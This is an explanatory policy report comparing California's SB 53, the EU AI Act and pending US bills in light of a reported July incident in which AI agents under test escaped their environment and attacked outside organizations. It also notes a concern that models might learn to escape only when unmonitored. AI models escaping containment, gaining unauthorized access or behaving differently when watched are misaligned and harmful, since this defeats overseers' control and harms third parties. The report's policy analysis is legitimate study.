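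None of the recommendations binds a developer yet. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that the September order did not itself require a shutoff. A governor can use an order to tell agencies what to study, what to prioritize, and how to use their existing powers, but not to change SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, create a new penalty, or give Cal OES power to shut down a private company's model.

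A governor can put indirect pressure on companies through state contracts. In March, Newsom signed an order on how the state buys generative AI. Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI* describes the order as unenforceable by itself, but predicts that the agencies' resulting actions will bind companies, mostly through purchasing. The state could presumably refuse to buy from a developer whose models lack a kill switch. That would matter little to a developer whose most dangerous model is a research prototype it never sells.

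The next governor can also easily revoke an order. Xavier Becerra, who won the November election, has promised to work with the legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Legislators could start introducing bills on 7 December. Newsom's agencies took only two months to produce their proposals, but turning them into law could easily take a year, as it did for SB 53.

### Broad duties in the EU AI Act

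The European Union's AI Act combines a broad standard with nearly all the other tools. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, but a company can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also add a model trained with fewer operations to the group because of its abilities or number of users.

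Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties:

- They must evaluate the model using up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use.
- They must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay".
- They must give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattacks.

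Words such as "adequate" leave a lot undecided. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that do can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the Act. Others must show compliance another way. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed.

The Code goes further than SB 53 in one important respect. A signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Alder, the invented company that tests its models for one afternoon and releases them whatever the results, would have trouble meeting that condition. It could set very lenient criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission could challenge them, whereas California's attorney general could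 do little as long as Alder followed its own framework.

The Code also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of laws protecting fundamental rights

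The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model caused the harm. This avoids much of the trouble with SB 53's deception category, which a developer may need weeks of investigation to apply. If the Act covered the July tests and the intrusion was serious enough, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report it. A report under the Code must also include much more than California's form requires, including the chain of events, a root cause analysis, and any pattern of near misses connected to the incident. Such a report should have revealed what OpenAI's staff saw in late May. The Code wouldn't clearly have required a report in May, because a near miss on its own is not a serious incident.

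### What the Commission can change and enforce

The Commission can amend the threshold of 10^25 operations when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated, and it can add other measures of a model's ability. It does this through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. They can extend that period by another three months. So the EU could change its threshold in well under a year without reopening the whole Act, and elected politicians would still have a veto.

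The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025. For models on the market before that date, the Act gives companies until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation.

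The Commission's notice about these powers, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists loss of control and offensive hacking among the risks that providers must address. Both occurred in July. Whether the Commission can respond depends on a provision near the start of the Act.

### The exemption for research and testing

Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" involving AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Under the same paragraph, other EU law still applies to this work, and the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Article 2(6) separately exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

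It can be argued that the July intrusion falls outside the Act because it happened during a test and the research prototype that drove it was never going to be on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, an exception repeated in *Recital 97*. If the prototype wasn't a general-purpose model under the Act, Article 55 didn't apply to it. The legislators meant to leave researchers alone, and OpenAI was researching how dangerous its models were.

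The counterargument is that the other model that took part, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product released in the same month as the attack. Once OpenAI had placed it on the EU market, further testing was no longer "prior to" its release there, so the exact dates matter. The same is true of any Anthropic model that was already on sale when it broke into an outside organization.

Article 55 refers to risks that come from a model's "development", a word that would have very little effect if everything before the release date were exempt. Pistillo therefore distinguishes whether the Act covers a model that stays inside a company from what a company must do before it releases a model that the Act does cover. For released models, the Code requires risk management throughout the model's life, including before release. The Act also requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning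 that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can happen before the model is finished. On this reading, the Commission could hold OpenAI responsible for failing to manage the risks of developing GPT-5.6 Sol, even if each test was exempt when it took place.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines could extend this argument to the prototype. They treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of that model's life cycle. The Commission might therefore treat the prototype and a model OpenAI sold in Europe as legally one model, but only if OpenAI built both from the same training run.

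Pistillo also considers whether internal use alone can bring a model under the Act. The Act covers AI systems that a company supplies "for own use in the Union", so a developer whose European staff use an unreleased system may have put it into service. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, which acknowledges in its summary of the memorandum that the position is less certain for general-purpose models than for systems. The argument also does little to bring the July incident under the Act, because Pistillo would still exempt testing before any internal deployment, and OpenAI's tests would have to count as use in the EU.

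Another argument is that the agents were in "real world conditions" when they attacked real servers. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the Act uses this phrase for temporary tests outside the laboratory that gather data and check whether a system complies. OpenAI had planned no such test, so the phrase doesn't fit an escape very well. A court might still decide that legislators exempted laboratory work because they assumed it would stay in the laboratory.

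The Commission's case is therefore fairly strong for models on sale and weak for a prototype unconnected to any of them. If courts accept this distinction, a developer that never sells its most dangerous model could face less regulation in Europe for it than for a safer model it does sell.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

By early December 2026, the Commission was still gathering information. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, considered them insufficient and formally requested more, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests cover external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026)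 had reported the inquiries in October.

The European Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the panel's page. The panel's independent experts advise on systemic risks.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

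The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had breached any organizations based in the EU. Such a breach would make it easier to show a risk within the EU. Reuters has linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

The timing also makes a fine harder to justify. OpenAI's duties under Article 55 were already in force during the July attack, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaching them until 2 August. OpenAI could argue that a fine for conduct in July would be retroactive punishment. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could identify a failure that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment that still left out what the tests had revealed.

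### Who ends up deciding

Update clauses work well for details that legislators know will change, but they help much less with an assumption that legislators didn't know they were making. The EU's legislators correctly expected a computing threshold to become outdated, so they let the Commission change it. They seem to have given less thought to a model that attacks outsiders while its developer is testing it. The Commission can't amend Article 2 by delegated act, so if the courts read the exemption broadly, Parliament and the Council will have to pass new legislation. California's legislature must do the same to change SB 53's definition of an incident.

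A broad duty copes better with surprises because it can cover events that nobody predicted. It closes gaps in the law by letting someone decide how it applies. Under the Code of Practice, the company first decides which risks are acceptable. The Commission decides whether to accept that judgment, whom to investigate, and how far the Act applies inside a laboratory. It could use the same discretion to raise the computing threshold after heavy lobbying, or to avoid pursuing a politically awkward case.

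This is still better than leaving the decision entirely to the company, if the Commission has enough staff who can tell a good risk assessment from a bad one. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported, before the enforcement powers began, that 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety. Those 40 have to check the judgments of several companies that each employ thousands of people and know far more than the office does about their own unreleased models.

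## Proposals in the US Congress and the dispute over state laws

SB 53 lets a developer decide how much risk to take, as long as it publishes how it decides. Several bills in Congress would give the federal government part of that decision. The mildest would require developers to report dangerous behavior by their models but let them continue. Others would let an official demand better precautions or order a company to stop.

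Control requires much more of officials than disclosure does. An official who can shut down a model has to judge how dangerous it is, perhaps within days, and a mistake could halt a useful model for months or let a dangerous one keep running. If an office only collects reports, it can be slow or confused without stopping anyone's work. Control also depends on reporting, because officials can't stop a test they don't know about.

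No such bill had become law by early December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, which could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, according to Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*.

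### The "catch-it-early" bill

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Merken and Scarcella quote him describing as a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill." The bill's text is dated 23 June, just over two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a developer to report certain events to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that they had happened. These events include a model trying to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards or gain unauthorized access to systems. They also include the theft of a model's weights, the discovery that a model could seriously help with hacking, weapons or automated AI research, and near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm.

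The duty to report a dangerous ability would fill a gap in current law by requiring a company to tell the government within a week, even if nothing had gone wrong.

The bill's exception for tests makes it harder to apply to what happened in July. A developer doesn't have to report attempts to evade control if they came solely from an evaluation designed to elicit them, the model wasn't in production use, and the behavior doesn't indicate what the model would do in production. OpenAI would have a better argument here than under SB 53, whose exception concerns tests of deception, because Moran's list includes gaining unauthorized access, which is roughly what a hacking benchmark is meant to elicit. But OpenAI designed its test to elicit attacks on targets inside the test, not on another company. It also released GPT-5.6 Sol that month, so one of the models may already have been in production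 use.

If the exception didn't apply, OpenAI would have had until early June, about five weeks before the attack, to report what its staff saw in late May. A report on the attack itself would have been due by 27 July, six days after OpenAI announced the attack. These dates assume that the reporting system was already running. The bill gives Commerce 180 days to decide which models it covers, so even if Congress had passed it immediately in June, the duty to report might not have begun until December.

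Commerce could subpoena records and fine a developer up to $2 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A report filed 30 days late could cost the developer up to $60 million. In return, nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, except to enforce the reporting law. Prosecutors and plaintiffs could still use evidence they found independently. A similar protection encourages pilots to report their mistakes.

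The bill also bars federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate the developer. An exception for preventing risks to national security or public safety might cover most of what an AI regulator does. But if courts read the exception narrowly, officials who learned from a report that a company's containment was poor could be unable to use that information to require better containment. That would undermine one of the main reasons for starting with reporting laws.

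The bill also sets no minimum severity for an attempt to get around safeguards. Commerce would have to narrow this category to avoid receiving too many reports of failed attempts to cheat.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), takes much of its structure from SB 53, including the threshold of 10^26 operations and most of the definition of catastrophic risk. But it defines a critical safety incident much more broadly. Theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt, and so would any "loss of control" of a frontier model.

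The bill doesn't define "loss of control". *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, takes the term to cover any model that breaks out of its test environment. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it has occurred. On the commentary's reading, OpenAI would have had to report the late-May sighting around the end of that month and the attack by 23 July. OpenAI could reply that an agent that briefly reaches the internet isn't out of control, so the commentary sensibly asks Congress to define the term in the bill.

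Such a rule could also have a bad side effect. If every escape leads to a federal report, developers will train their models not to escape. The commentary warns that this training could produce models with no tendency to escape, or models that try to escape only when they are not monitored. Either outcome would lead to fewer reports.

The reports might not contain much, because the FRONTIER Act requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and leaves any other contents to later regulations. The commentary also criticizes the bill for giving the office that receives the reports no power to subpoena more information, which Moran's bill would provide. Combining the FRONTIER Act's simple reporting trigger with the investigative powers in Moran's bill would work better than either bill alone.

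The FRONTIER Act goes beyond disclosure in other ways. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which could stop Alder, the invented company, from promising just one afternoon of testing. The very largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Nobody can reliably measure the benefits or the risk, so much would depend on the assessor's judgment.

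The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 days, renewable after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

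This power probably wouldn't have stopped the July attack. An agent reaching the internet in late May was poor evidence that more than 50 people were about to die or that a billion dollars of damage was coming. OpenAI learned of the attack only after it was over. Emergency orders are better suited to cases where the developer and the government both know about a danger but disagree about how serious it is.

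Under the bill, Commerce could raise the computing threshold by regulation but could not lower it. If smaller models turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would give a similar shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security, as described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). It would require companies to report incidents and build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their models. It would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. A shutdown would have come too late in July, as would an emergency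 order.

### The Senate's duty of care

Senate negotiators considered a broader approach. In September, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that they were debating a "duty of care" that would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask for proof. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A few days earlier, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) had described a role for federal courts.

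A duty of care applies even before an incident, so OpenAI would have owed reasonable care throughout its hacking tests. Its failure to turn on its monitoring system would be good evidence that it fell short. The Secretary could have demanded proof of precautions in May, but would have needed some reason to ask. Unless the law also required reports, the Secretary might not have had one until Hugging Face announced the attack. A power to block releases would not have applied to a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

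This proposal was still being negotiated and had not been introduced as a bill when Reuters reported on it. Three weeks later, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for future legislation in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). They include a federal role in testing models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

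| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Senate duty of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Dangerous behavior or ability, theft of weights, or a near miss | Loss of control, theft of weights, certain deception, or a catastrophe | None; the duty is continuous |
| Main duty | Report within 7 days | Report within 72 hours; larger developers also need a framework and audits | Take reasonable precautions and prove it on request |
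| Enforcer | Commerce Department | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general; Commerce for emergency orders | Commerce secretary, possibly with the courts |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | No fine reported; the government could block a model |
| Status | Introduced, not enacted | Introduced, not enacted | Proposal under negotiation in September |
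| Report due on the late-May sighting | Early June, unless the test exception applies | Around the end of May, if it was a loss of control | None reported |

Other proposals in Congress are narrower, such as the bills to amend the federal hacking statute and to protect AI whistleblowers.

### Anthropic's bill and Amodei's outline

AI companies are also proposing laws to regulate themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic put forward a bill that defines a catastrophe as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*). SB 53 uses the same thresholds, and the July attack fell far below them.

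In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a more demanding plan in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

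Of these measures, inside evaluators are the most likely to have made a difference in July. The OpenAI staff who dealt with the compromised system didn't understand what the earlier escape meant, and someone whose only job was to look for danger might have. The waiting period wouldn't have applied to the attack, because OpenAI was using the agents in a hacking test, not to build another model.

The wait is aimed at a different danger, in which each model speeds up work on the next until nobody has time to check any of them. METR estimates that the length of task models can do doubles about every 110 days, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would be shorter than one doubling. It could still be long enough for useful work, since the independent investigators of the July incident published their findings four weeks after agreeing terms with OpenAI. But the wait would help only if testers had full access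 to the model and someone could extend the wait when the testers found a problem.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). A licensing system or a mandatory delay could make it harder for smaller rivals to overtake the leading companies.

Safety groups also worry about company influence, but they expect it to make the rules too weak. ARI (2026) and other groups told senators in September that the government, "not AI companies," must set binding safety standards. Their letter came before Anthropic's bill and did not address it. The groups argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies choose to disclose.

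Some evidence supports the safety groups' version of the complaint. CSIS found that state bills close to existing industry practice had become law while stricter ones had failed. It also notes that Anthropic published a model transparency framework for legislators while states were debating their bills. This suggests that companies' preferences affect what legislators consider reasonable, but it doesn't show that Anthropic wrote the state laws. Copying a practice that companies already follow is also an easy way to pass a workable bill.

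Sacks's charge fits some proposals better than others. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so they would hardly affect a start-up. Amodei's waiting period would probably burden Anthropic more than most companies, since it has some of the strongest models. A rule can also be good even if it benefits the company that proposes it. The proposals would be easier to trust if government staff set the standards and chose the testers, as the safety groups also want.

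### How preemption became part of the bargain

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a conflicting state law. Congress can also preempt state law by barring states from regulating a subject at all.

Congress has so far declined to preempt state AI laws. In 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on many of these laws as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Later that year, Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill and failed.

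President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and CSIS notes that it also outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law.

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state AI laws. Soon afterwards, a bipartisan group of three House members introduced a transparency bill, H.R. 8094, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*.

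By June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, frontier developers would have had federal duties similar to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as LawAI describes them.

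The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would preempt state law more narrowly. It would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office calls these "new" obligations but names the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States would keep their general laws, rules on how people and businesses use AI, protections for children, and control over what state agencies buy.

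California's suit against OpenAI should therefore survive, because it relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law. But in future cases the state could no longer rely on SB 53's duty to follow a safety framework.

### One national rule or several state ones

A national rule has practical advantages. Developers train a model once and offer it everywhere, so one state's requirements can affect how they release it nationwide. Federal officials can also compare an incident report with secret intelligence that a state office would never see. Londono (2026) argues for a single preemptive law in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, and cites experience with other digital technologies in calling a patchwork of state rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating."

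That cost is probably small for frontier developers now. The three state laws share most of their text, and a company can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest version of each duty. For example, CSIS lists a 72-hour reporting deadline in New York, while California allows 15 days for most incidents, so a company that always reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. The case for a single rule would be stronger if states began to impose incompatible requirements, such as different months-long tests of the same ability.

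The argument for state laws is that nobody knows yet which rules work. CSIS calls the states "important test beds" and says their experience should inform a federal law. Illinois will soon require audits that California doesn't, and in a few years people will be able to compare the results. California's agencies also produced detailed proposals within four months of the July incident, while none of the federal bills had passed.

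The states have experimented less than this suggests, though, since three versions of nearly the same rule don't provide much evidence about alternatives.

OpenAI supports a middle course it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass closely matching laws that together form a national standard Congress can later adopt. This would avoid some of the problems of differing state laws without waiting for Congress. But it also discourages states from departing from the common text, even to fix a known flaw. A company that helps shape the first state's law could also influence all the others.

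Congress could instead set a floor, meaning minimum duties that states may add to. Federal health-privacy rules, for example, leave stricter state protections in place. ARI and its allies want a floor for AI. It would keep the benefits of state experiments, but it wouldn't give developers the single set of rules they want. A ceiling would give them that, but everyone would then depend on Congress to fix mistakes. The June draft's three-year limit was a reasonable compromise, because states could have acted again if the federal system turned out badly.

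### Preemption without a replacement

If Congress overrode the state frontier laws without replacing them, those laws would no longer require developers to publish or follow a safety framework. Cal OES would stop receiving compulsory incident reports and summaries of internal risk, and Illinois's audits would never start. Companies could continue these practices voluntarily or abandon them without penalty. European duties would still apply to models sold in the EU, and the federal government would keep whatever pre-release access to new models companies had agreed to give it.

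The effect on lawsuits would depend on how much state law Congress displaced. If it left general state law intact, a state could still sue a company that caused harm or lied about safety, but would have a much harder time discovering a danger beforehand. A broad ban on state regulation of AI might threaten claims based on public nuisance or on laws like California's AB 316, which bars the defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

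Even a bill that includes replacement duties could leave developers with no state duty and no working federal one for a time. The FRONTIER Act gives Commerce 180 days to set up incident reporting and wouldn't require developers to have a federal framework for at least a year, so there would be a gap if preemption took effect immediately. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its replacement begins.

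Employees could also lose protection. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. Employees, like other members of the public, could in fact use its incident-reporting system, but the bill wouldn't stop their employers from firing them for it. In California, section 1102.5 would still protect an employee who reported a violation of the new federal law to a government agency. Employees in states with weaker laws might not be protected.

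A court could also create the gap. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that nothing in the FRONTIER Act makes preemption depend on the federal duties remaining in force. If a judge struck down the disclosure requirements under the First Amendment, the ban on state requirements could remain. The commentary notes that Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that restores the states' powers if the federal duties cease to apply.
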